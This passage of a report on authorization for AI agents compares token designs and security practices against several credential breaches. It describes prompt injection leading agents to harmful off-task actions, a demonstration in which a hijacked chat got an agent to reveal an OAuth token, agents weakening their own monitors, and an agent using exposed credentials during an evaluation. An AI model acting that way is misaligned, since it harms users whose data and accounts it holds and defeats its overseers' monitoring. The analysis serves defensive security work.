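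The models chose an action outside the task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. With the broad token, 1,649 of those actions succeeded, and the rest failed for other reasons. The rate of harmful actions with that token ranged from 8.9% to 37.8%, depending on the model. The narrower permissions reduced the rate to zero and blocked no request that the task permitted. One of the three narrower setups also used a sender-constrained token and another used a separate policy program, but neither addition improved on the narrow scope alone. Injected text misled the models equally often in every setup, because the requests were the same.

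A smaller test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for the security of agents. Injected attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permission and in none with narrow permission. The agents completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad permission and 6 of the runs with narrow permission, so the test shows little about whether narrow permission interferes with useful work.

The main experiment was also much easier than real use, because the researcher specified the permitted actions and resources for each scenario, while a real user gives the agent only a sentence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

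### How PAuth works out the limits

PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues proposed in March 2026, derives the limits from the user's request. Each service works out for itself which calls the request implies, and accepts those without asking the user. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000. If the user is Ana, it runs like this:

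1. Ana signs the text of her request. Her assistant's software sends it to the card company and the bank, along with a list of the tools that each offers.
2. At each service, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program breaks the restrictions, the model gets two more tries. After that, the service authorizes nothing in advance.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model, extracts from the program only the parts that determine the calls to that service. The service never runs the program itself.
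4. The assistant asks the card company for the balance. The card company returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which records both the number and the call that produced it.
5. The assistant asks the bank to transfer $300 to the card company and attaches the envelope.
6. The bank checks the card company's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and that a quarter of it is 300, and makes the transfer.

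Step 3 produces a *natural-language slice*, which describes the call that the service should receive. The bank's slice specifies Ana's account, the card company as the recipient and `balance / 4` as the amount, on the condition that `balance > 1000`. In general, a slice contains a condition *g* and an expression *eᵢ* for each value in the call. If *D* is the data in the signed envelopes, the service accepts a call with values *v₁, …, vₙ* only if *g(D)* is true and *vᵢ = eᵢ(D)* for every *i*.

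The envelope is necessary because the bank and the card company never contact each other, and the bank sees only what the assistant delivers. Without a signature, a compromised assistant could claim a balance of $4,000 and pay $1,000.

If the assistant instead asks for $301, or for a transfer to somebody named John, the bank asks Ana whether she wants that transfer. When Sharma and colleagues write that PAuth "blocks" a call, they mean that it triggers this question, so an attack can still succeed if Ana approves without reading.

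### Who interprets the request

PAuth doesn't require the assistant to be trustworthy, but it depends on each service's language model to translate the request correctly, each service to report its own data truthfully, and Ana to review the text before she signs it.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody can inject instructions into the model at each service because it has no access to the web. But the model reads the list of tools from every connected service, and a malicious service could put instructions in its own entries. The researchers' tests don't cover this kind of attack.

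The strongest objection is that people's requests are ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues reply that this is a separate problem, since OAuth's scopes are too broad even for a clear request such as the $100 transfer to Bob. They add that an agent can resolve unclear requests by restating them for the user to confirm. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers plain OAuth scopes, but it relies largely on Ana and the untrusted assistant to clarify requests.

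For example, a request may refer to the third email address in a contacts file. The mail service can't predict that address, so it gives the slice a placeholder that no value can match, and later asks Ana to approve the message. The assistant can avoid this interruption by looking up the address first and highlighting it in the request that Ana signs. If somebody has tampered with the file, she is protected only if she notices that the highlighted address is wrong.

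The same thing happens when the assistant composes text, because no service can predict the wording. If Ana asks for a polite note to Ben, she has to approve the finished message or sign a request that already contains it. PAuth can save her many approvals in a chain of payments, but for AI-written email it comes close to requiring her approval for every message.

### How PAuth performed, and what services would have to change

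Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from those tasks. Some calls changed an amount or a recipient, while others used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition.

| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Reworded to be complete | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

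The first row better reflects ordinary use. In 29 tasks, the original wording referred to a file or left out a value, such as the time of a restaurant booking, and the researchers filled in what was missing. Two of them inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the full test, and three other models made no mistakes on parts of that test.

They argue that a translation error would nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule would permit an attack only if it happened to match the attacker's exact amount and recipient. This is convincing for random errors, but less so for a misreading that an attacker can predict, such as confusing two people called Bob.

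The benchmark also doesn't include cases where the assistant repeats a permitted call. The check that Sharma and colleagues describe compares a call with the slice but doesn't count how often the assistant has already made that call, so it is unclear what would stop a compromised assistant from paying Bob his $100 twice.

Translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and each service pays separately. A single request could cost up to about $0.19 in one test setup with five services. The researchers don't report how long translation takes.

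Every service that wants this protection has to run a language model and check envelopes. It also sees the full text of the request, so the bank would learn about any other errand Ana included. Sharma and colleagues respond that services can adopt PAuth one at a time and add it to an existing MCP server without changing the server's tools. For less sensitive websites, an organization could run a trusted intermediary that makes the checks and then uses ordinary OAuth tokens. That intermediary would hold broad tokens for many users, as Composio did.

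They report no live deployment. All the tests used mock services and invented data.

### Macaroons and tokens that the holder can narrow

A program can't narrow most OAuth tokens it holds and has to ask the authorization server for a weaker one. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token that its holder can narrow without asking the server. A *macaroon* carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and any holder can add caveats but can't remove them.

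It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key *k* and gives Ana's assistant a macaroon with the identifier *id*. The assistant adds two caveats before passing it to a mail agent:

- The mail service computes *t₀* = HMAC(*k*, *id*) and gives the assistant *id* and *t₀*.
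- The assistant computes *t₁* = HMAC(*t₀*, "recipient is Ben").
- It then computes *t₂* = HMAC(*t₁*, "before 9:15") and gives the mail agent *id*, the two caveats and *t₂*.

When the mail agent presents the macaroon, the mail service starts from *k* and repeats the calculation. If the result is *t₂*, nobody has altered the list of caveats, and the service checks the request against each one. To drop the time limit, the mail agent would need *t₁*, which it never received.

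These caveats restrict the mail agent but not the assistant, which still has the broader macaroon, *t₀*, and could send anything if injected text misled it. To restrict the assistant too, another person or program would have to add the caveats before the assistant receives the macaroon, and would again have to work out what Ana's sentence permits. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design that uses macaroons between agents, treats the exact minimum of permissions for an arbitrary request as impossible to derive, and selects suitable restrictions by retrieval instead. Sharma and colleagues add that a caveat has a fixed value, so it can limit a payment to $100 but not to a quarter of a balance that hasn't been looked up yet.

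Macaroons also lack a standard, which Madden (2024) lists in slides on the subject as a reason not to use them. They can still carry OAuth's usual limits on scope, audience and expiry as caveats. At least one company, the cloud host Fly.io, has built on them, and Madden recommends its published macaroon code.

### AIP's signed chain across MCP and agent-to-agent calls

A service needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also forge one. This matters little if only the mail service has the key, but if several services accepted the same token, they would all have to trust one another not to forge it. *AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) proposes public-key signatures instead, which a service can check without being able to produce them.

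AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, builds on an existing token format called Biscuit. The token is a series of signed blocks, and each agent that passes on work adds one. Prakash's example is a research request, which for Ana would go as follows:

1. Her employer's system signs the first block. It permits the search and email tools for 30 minutes, with a budget of $5.
2. Her assistant adds a block that passes the work to a research agent. It narrows the permission to search and the budget to $1, and gives the purpose of the work. The assistant signs the block with its own key.
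3. The research agent calls a search tool over MCP and sends the whole token in a header of the request.
4. The search server checks all the signatures, confirms that the second block permits no more than the first, and returns the results.
5. The research agent can add a closing block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result.

The same token works over Agent-to-Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents that give each other tasks. The token is carried in the task's metadata, so a chain can begin with an A2A task and end with an MCP call without losing its history.

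AIP narrows permission at each step, but its simplest settings don't limit an agent to one task. They restrict only the choice of tools, the budget, the number of handovers and the expiry time. An agent that may use the email tool can send any message with it, unless somebody writes a more detailed policy. The stated purpose doesn't limit the agent either, because services check only that it isn't blank. The token sets a maximum budget but doesn't record how much has been spent, so the agent's own software has to keep the running total.

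Prakash's measurements mainly show that the checks are fast. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five handovers takes less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with two agents and a real language model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total time of about 2.7 seconds.

The security test is less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, exceeding AIP's limit on handovers and leaving its purpose field blank, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. Prakash suggests comparing AIP with a real OAuth system as a next step.

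### Does token exchange lose the original chain?

When an OAuth token exchange produces a new token, RFC 8693's nested `act` claims can record earlier agents. Prakash argues for AIP partly on the grounds that the new token has "no record of the original authorization chain", which is not true in general.

Prakash's statement is true only where the authorization server is not set up to record the agents. But even a complete record lacks the permissions at each step and the agents' own signatures. AIP's advantage is that each agent signs its own handover and the token keeps the limits from every step.

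The holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't narrow it without the authorization server, as Prakash correctly notes. That server can also refuse a handover or ask Ana about an unfamiliar agent. An AIP agent, however, can pass its permission to anyone, within the token's limits, without contacting a server.

### Cancelling a token that services check by themselves

The strongest objection to AIP is that this independence makes tokens hard to revoke. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that if a service verifies a token without contacting anyone, it cannot learn that the token has been cancelled. A service could look up each token first, but that adds a delay and requires a central system to be available. The other option is to make tokens expire after about five minutes.

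Prakash limited AIP tokens to lifetimes of under an hour and left a full revocation system for a second version. A fast agent can still do a lot in that time. AIP doesn't stop a thief from replaying a stolen token before it expires, and relies on the encrypted connection to keep the token from being copied.

AIP is part of JamJet, an agent platform that also hosts Prakash's other protocols. The tests ran on one computer, and Prakash reports no deployment with real users.

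### Combining the employer's, the user's and the session's limits

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep permissions out of the token. Their framework, published in June, stores them in a central graph, and services query it before each action. An agent gets access only where three limits overlap:

| Limit | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing permissions | The employer or the owner of the data | Ana may view the project folder |
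| Delegation | Ana, and then each agent that passes on work | The assistant may act for her for one hour |
| Session scope | Ana's choices or another trusted system | This session covers the web department |

In the authors' terms, agent *a* may use permission *r* on object *o* only if there is a person *u* for whom all of this is true:

- *u* has permission *r* on *o*.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
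- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules guarantee this if the employer's existing rules meet certain conditions. They also prove that adding the framework doesn't change anyone's own permissions, so an employer can keep its rules for staff and add the ones for agents.

Revocation is much easier here than in AIP. If Ana withdraws her delegation, the graph loses one link, and the next check fails for her assistant and every agent that depended on that link.

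The proof requires only that *some* suitable person exists, who may not be the person the agent is working for. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant, both have delegated to it, and only Ben may view the payroll folder. If the assistant has a session that covers the folder, the check succeeds because of Ben, even when the assistant is working for Ana. The published rules connect a session to an agent but not to the person the agent is working for. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, which an employer could avoid by giving each person's assistant a separate identity.

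The rules also don't guarantee that access narrows along a chain. Access depends only on the last agent's session, so an assistant whose session covers one department could delegate to an agent whose session covers the whole company. Ibrahim and Li let whoever writes the policy decide how scopes are ordered, and they list a formal treatment of narrowing as future work.

Another objection is that every service must consult the central system before each action, and an action that bypasses it has no protection. The design also assumes a single trusted domain that all the agents can reach, which suits one company better than a chain of suppliers. The paper argues that the checks remain fast. In its largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, the framework raised the median check time from about 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average more than doubled because a few checks became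 much slower.

The tests used synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. Ibrahim and Li illustrate the framework with a team of coding agents, but report no deployment. Like AIP's simplest settings, the framework would let Ana's assistant use a mailbox or a folder for a limited time, but would not specify which message to send.

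## Design principles tested against the cases

Most proposals for task-sized permission have no reported deployment, so a company running agents today has to rely mainly on older measures it can already buy or configure. Each measure would have stopped some of the intrusions at a particular step and had no effect on others.

### Least privilege and an identity for each agent

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its work requires. An agent needs its own identity for this, because administrators grant permissions to identities. If Ana's assistant shares a service account with the nightly backup job, the account needs both programs' permissions, so each program can do whatever the other can.

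*Back to the Future*, a 27 August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. The post describes two common shortcuts that prevent this. People share their passwords with agents, and developers use their own computers and accounts to run agents. In both cases the agent can do everything the person can, and a service can't tell them apart.

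The SPIFFE framework can automatically give each program its own identity. It checks facts about a running program, such as where it runs, and issues the program a short-lived certificate or signed token. South points out that this relies on control of the machines, so an outside supplier may have no way to verify the result. Otsuka and colleagues add that such a credential proves which program is running but not what it will do next. An agent that follows injected instructions therefore still has a valid identity.

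The main drawback is the administrative work. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Somebody has to own each new identity, review its permissions and delete it when the work ends. Klue's intruder may have got in with a credential for a prototype the company had abandoned. South recommends SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts, and describes an experimental extension for agents. If an administrator deleted an agent's record, every connected system would remove that agent's access.

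Hagverdiyev's experiment is the best controlled evidence for least privilege. In it, narrow permissions reduced harmful actions to zero, but the researcher had worked out the right limits beforehand.

### Short lifetimes and rotation

A token that expires after five minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day. Regularly replacing longer-lived credentials, known as rotation, has a similar effect because the old copies stop working. But programs then need new credentials all the time, and an agent stops working if the system that issues them fails.

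Short-lived access tokens help little against a thief who also has the refresh token. An authorization server can rotate refresh tokens so that each works only once. If the thief uses the stolen token first, the legitimate program later presents a token that the server has already replaced. The server can treat that as a sign that the token was copied and cancel the whole grant. The thief has access until then, which may be long enough to export a customer database.

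On Vertex AI the stolen tokens were already short-lived, but malicious code in the agent could ask the metadata service for another.

Expiry matters more for forgotten credentials. A 90-day limit would have disabled the years-old leaked secrets that GitGuardian found still working and many of the keys that customers had pasted into old support tickets. But it would not stop an agent that finds a secret on the day it leaks.

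### How sender-constrained tokens work

OAuth has two main ways to make a stolen token useless without a key. One is *mutual TLS*, which uses the encrypted connection between two programs. Usually only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens, but here the client does too:

1. The assistant connects to the authorization server with its own certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
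2. The authorization server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the certificate.
3. The assistant connects to the calendar service with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The calendar service compares the certificate with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses the request if they don't match.

The other is *DPoP* (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which puts the proof in the request itself:

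1. The assistant creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It signs its token request with the private key and includes the public key. The authorization server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For each request to the calendar service, the assistant signs a new proof. This contains the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
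4. The calendar service checks the signature, compares the key with the token's fingerprint, and confirms that the proof is recent and belongs to this request.

A thief who copies the token from a log can't sign a new proof. A copied proof fits only one request and soon expires, and the service can refuse a proof whose number it has seen before.

Mutual TLS requires the company to manage certificates for all its clients. It is also harder to use when a proxy receives the encrypted connection for the calendar service, because the proxy must pass on the certificate details. DPoP avoids these problems but requires a signature for every request. Both work only if the service that receives the token checks the key. According to NIST, DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft.

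### Would key-bound tokens have stopped the Drift thieves?

If Salesforce had required proof of a key that the intruders didn't have, the tokens they copied from Drift would have been useless. The closest test of this was at Okta, where a list of approved network addresses stopped a stolen Drift token. Such a list is a cruder check than a key, but it also limits which senders can use the token.

Drift's software would have needed the key for its own calls, so if Drift had kept the key in a file or an environment variable beside the tokens, the intruders could have copied both. Drift could instead have used a key service that signs requests but never releases the key. The intruders would then have needed continued access to that service to use the tokens, and each signature would have left a record at Drift. Once Salesloft had cut off that access, the copied tokens would have stopped working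 at every customer.

Even so, the intruders might have had enough time, since exporting Cloudflare's tickets took just over three minutes.

Refresh tokens are a further weakness because DPoP ties them to the client's key only when the client has no credential of its own, such as a phone app. A server application like Drift usually has a client secret, and OAuth relies on that secret to protect the refresh token. A thief with both the secret and the refresh token could request a new access token and bind it to their own key. Salesloft has not said whether the intruders had Drift's client secrets.

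Key-bound tokens would probably have stopped the theft only if Drift had also kept its keys and client credentials where nobody could copy them. Such tokens would not have protected customers who had connected Drift to other services with plain API keys.

### Brokered calls

A broker holds the token and makes the call for the agent, as Composio does for its customers. Since the token never reaches the language model, nobody can get the model to reveal it.

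IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes a demonstration of that risk using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. Okta's researchers played an attacker who had taken over a user's chat account, and they got an agent with full access to the user's computer to reveal an OAuth token. The article gives no success rate, so it shows only that an agent's caution doesn't reliably protect a token.

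Brokers can also help with older services. South describes a gateway that checks an agent's modern identity token, then swaps it for the plain API key that the older service expects. The employer can set rules at the gateway without changing the service.

An agent can still misuse its access through a broker. If injected text causes Ana's assistant to try to send a competitor a price list through the broker, the broker will send it unless one of its rules blocks the request. Every call also depends on the broker being available, and whoever runs the broker can see the data that passes through it.

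### The Composio breach, where the broker was the target

At Composio the attacker went for the broker itself and obtained tokens for about 5,000 connections. No customer's agent had to reveal anything.

If developers kept their own tokens instead of leaving them with a broker, there would probably be fewer large thefts and more small ones. An attacker would have to break into each developer's systems separately, and one success would expose far fewer users. But many small developers would protect their tokens less well than Composio did. The public evidence doesn't show which arrangement would do more harm in total.

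It may be better to give the token only to the parts of the broker that need it. The sandbox, where Composio's attacker ran code, can run the tool and prepare a request without ever holding the token. A second, much smaller component can then add the token and send the request only to the service that issued the token. A malicious GitHub tool could still make harmful requests to GitHub while it ran, but it couldn't copy the token for later use.

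It is unclear whether this split would have protected the 5,000 connections, because Composio hasn't explained how the attacker got from the sandbox to the tokens. The split would have prevented the theft if the code read the tokens as they passed through, but not if the attacker reached the token store by another route. It also would not have stopped calls made with a stolen Composio API key.

### Administrator control over consent

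Vercel's breach, which began when one employee gave Context.ai access, is the best argument for letting administrators decide which outside apps employees may connect. South recommends a central policy partly because it saves employees from approving each tool separately.

Administrator approval takes time, and an employee who has to wait a week for a useful tool may instead paste company documents into a private account, where the administrator has no control. Similarly, NIST says consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. Consumers also have no administrator to decide for them.

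Central consent does not protect companies when the approved supplier loses the tokens. Companies had deliberately connected Drift. In the ARTEX case, an administrator's earlier approval made the leaked application secret usable without any user. Administrators therefore also have to limit what each approved app can do and check later whether anybody still uses it.

### Human approval of consequential actions

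An agent may work for hours after Ana has given it a task, so it can't rely on her watching the screen when it needs permission to pay a bill. South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for this:

1. The assistant asks the authorization server for permission and includes a short description of the payment.
2. The server sends a request to Ana's phone.
3. The assistant continues with other work.
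4. Ana approves, and the assistant gets its token. It can check for her answer at intervals, or the server can notify it.

Approval becomes less useful the more often agents ask for it. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which someone with a stolen password keeps sending sign-in prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". An agent that asks constantly also trains its user to tap "approve". Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA can't keep up with the number of decisions autonomous agents make. NIST mentions, as one remedy, a "flight plan" that lists the actions an agent intends to take so that the user can approve them together.

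NIST also warns about questions that come from the agent's side. MCP's *elicitation* feature allows a request for more information in the middle of a task, and a malicious request could ask for Ana's password. Under the protocol, the feature should not be used for sensitive information. South describes an extension that sends the user to a trusted web page instead, so the secret doesn't pass through the assistant.

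Requiring human approval would have made little difference to most of the thefts. The people who stole tokens from Drift sent requests directly to Salesforce, so they would have bypassed any confirmation page in the chatbot. At Vercel, the chain began when a person approved the connection. But approval might have helped at Composio. If somebody had reviewed each change to a tool before it ran, the malicious definitions might not have reached the sandbox, though automatic repairs would have been much slower.

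Software can check far more requests than people can. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the task. In their review of 89 sources, they name two main unsolved problems, which are enforcement during the task and limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted calls. For example, reading every support ticket in three minutes is abnormal for a chat tool, even though reading one may be normal.

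### Logging and fast revocation

A record of what an agent did is safer with the service the agent used than in the agent's own systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that agents have weakened their own monitors and recommends treating their accounts of their actions only as claims. Cloudflare's case supports this, since the company could reconstruct the theft from its logs even though the intruders had deleted their export job.

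Logs cost money to keep, and they can themselves collect passwords that agents read.

Fast revocation requires a list of existing tokens that names someone who can cancel each one. It also requires someone to notice the theft and warn the service that has to cancel the token. The TechRadar piece reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened.

Even a quick response may come too late to prevent the first loss, as Klue's did. Revoking tokens mainly limits how long an intrusion lasts, but it is still necessary because a refresh token might otherwise keep working for months.

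### Permission to use what an agent acquires

All these measures concern access that somebody has already granted. An agent can also gain access while it works, for instance when a cloud service returns a new credential. In September, Zhu and Wang (2026) proposed in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that a system decide separately whether the agent may use such access.

Their main example is an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The price is right, the provider is approved and the order arrives. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and can contact outside systems. Every check on the purchase succeeds, because none of them examines what the delivered computer can do. If Ben's agent makes the purchase, the proposed system handles it in six steps:

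1. The agent *proposes* the purchase, and the system checks whether it is allowed.
2. The system *reserves* the $20, so that the agent can't spend it twice.
3. It *dispatches* the order to the cloud provider.
4. It puts the new computer's credential in *quarantine*, where the agent can't use it.
5. It *resolves* what the credential really permits by asking the provider, without relying on what the agent requested.
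6. It *activates* the credential only if those permissions, together with everything else the agent already has, stay within the limits for the task.

Ben's agent only ever receives a reference to the credential, and a broker makes the calls. The broker checks every protected action again and issues a permit that works once.

This puts a check on each arrow in the credential graph that leads to a new credential. Step 6 checks the whole graph because individually harmless permissions can be dangerous together. A limit might allow an agent to read confidential files or to publish on the web, but not both. Zhu and Wang also consider an agent that signs up for four free accounts under four names when its limit is one. A spending limit would not prevent this because the accounts cost nothing. If the agent gets a refund but the credential still works, the system gives back the money but keeps counting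 the credential.

Some cloud platforms already do part of this check. Amazon requires one permission to start a computer and another to attach a particular role to it, and Google has a similar rule for service accounts. Zhu and Wang want a general version that covers accounts, credentials and new agents from any provider.

In a test of the rules on 60 prepared sequences across five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with MCP and Docker, which runs programs in containers, it completed both harmless cases, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorized container. These results show that the implementation follows its own rules on cases its designers chose, but not how often a real agent would bring back something the rules had not anticipated, or how many useful tasks the system would interrupt.

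The proposal suits credentials that a provider issues in response to a registered request. It is less suited to passwords found in tickets, emails or code repositories, which were the most common way that access grew in the breaches. Such a password arrives as ordinary text, so the broker might not recognize it as a credential that should be quarantined. The agent could then try it on any service it can contact. The system can still stop this if every outgoing request has to pass through the broker, because the broker would have no approved permission that matches the request.

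Zhu and Wang state that their proofs assume the broker handles every relevant action, providers' information is genuine and nobody breaches the broker. The last assumption failed in the Composio attack. The proposal also wouldn't help against ARTEX, because attackers won't run their own agents behind a broker that restricts them. It is better suited to cases like the OpenAI agent that used exposed credentials during an evaluation.

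### The principles and the five cases

The table assumes that a company had applied each principle correctly and that the services it used supported that principle. "Broken" marks a link that the principle would probably have stopped, and "left" marks one that it would not have. "Unclear" means there is too little public information to tell. The ARTEX column covers the search for leaked application secrets, and the Vertex AI column covers the two studies of Agent Engine.

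| Principle | Drift | Vercel | Composio | Vertex AI | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and separate identities | Broken: bulk export of tickets, if Drift didn't need them. Left: sales contacts | Unclear: how the intruder got from Google to Vercel | Unclear: what the internal systems could do | Broken: the default account's access to company files | Left: the sign-in. Unclear: how much of the key store the application needed |
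| Short lifetimes and rotation | Broken: old keys in tickets. Left: stolen refresh tokens, until the server noticed | Broken: later use of customers' secrets. Unclear: the Google token | Unclear: how long the tokens lasted | Left: code could request a new token | Unclear: how old the leaked secret was |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Unclear: where Drift would have kept the keys | Unclear: where Context.ai would have kept the keys | Left: calls from inside the sandbox. Unclear: copied tokens | Broken: use on another computer. Left: use inside the agent | Left: the thief could bind a new token to their own key |
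| Broker | Left: Drift's own token store | Broken: theft of secrets that a broker had replaced. Left: the Google token | Left: the broker's own tokens | Broken: code reading the token, if only the broker could get it. Left: calls the broker allowed | Broken: the leak, if the code never contained the secret |
| Administrator control over consent | Left: customers had chosen Drift | Broken: the grant to Context.ai, if no administrator approved it | Left: connections that users had approved | Left: there was no consent step | Left: an administrator had already consented |
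| Human approval | Left: direct calls with stolen tokens | Left: the employee had approved the grant | Broken: malicious tools, if a reviewer noticed them | Unclear: whether a reviewer would notice hidden code | Left: no user took part |
| Logging and fast revocation | Broken: access after 20 August. Left: data already copied | Unclear: when the intruder stole and first used the token | Broken: later use of most tokens. Left: data already copied | Unclear: there was no real intrusion to detect | Left: the first five minutes |
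| Runtime authorization | Left: the intruders bypassed the agent | Left: the intruder bypassed the agent | Left: the design assumes a safe broker | Broken: a new agent with the default account, if a broker handled its deployment | Left: the attacker controlled the agent |

Some cells are marked "unclear" mainly because the companies' bulletins give too little detail to judge whether a principle would have helped. The researchers who studied Vertex AI published every step, so it is much easier to see where a measure would have worked in that case.

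### What OpenID, OWASP and NIST recommend

The official guidance covers most of these principles, but nearly all of it is preliminary. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, which South edited, recommends existing standards, minimal permissions, a managed life cycle for agents and clear logs, but it is not itself a standard. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, the foundation's group that studies threats to agents described a gap between the fine-grained control people expect from identity systems and what organizations have put in place (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

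OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Otsuka and colleagues found that it lists ten major risks and ways to reduce each, but defines no identity protocol and no controls specific enough to implement directly.

NIST has published the most on this subject. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is written for government agencies and cloud providers. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 22 December 2025, accepted comments until 30 January 2026, and still called it a draft that August.

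NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) followed on 5 February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and took comments until 2 April. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should change with each task and how to revoke its keys. It drew about 650 replies, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

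Those replies helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on its blog on 27 October. Biometric Update summarizes them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity that people can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what the agent may do should be separate from its own decisions, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

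The NCCoE plans to turn this work into a practical guide. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still asking for comments to help decide the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now have to use in place of "AI".)

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to extend the present systems or replace them. NIST wants to build on OAuth and similar standards, and Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity work, says more respondents favour this than a fresh start. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need a new identity system because the present ones assume a stable human user. The breaches give some support to NIST's approach, since most began with ordinary failures that existing standards already address, such as stolen tokens and excessive permissions. They provide less evidence about long chains of agents, where the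 standards are weakest.

On human approval, the documents differ more in emphasis. South presents CIBA as a way to keep a person involved, while NIST's August post focuses more on the danger of asking for approval too often. NIST acknowledges that there may be no standard for balancing human involvement against that danger.

The August post also doesn't cover what a company should do when a supplier loses its tokens, although this is how the Drift, Vercel and Composio breaches reached other companies.

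NIST and two other US agencies published further voluntary practices on 16 October, for incidents that occur while developers train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include minimal access, single-use computers, and a monitored gateway that lets agents contact only approved addresses. The TechRadar piece objects that the practices cover monitoring of the model, its software and the network but not OAuth grants and API tokens. The practices also classify an action caused by prompt injection as "instructed", so if injected text made an agent forward Ana's mail, that alone would not meet the document's definition of a control incident.
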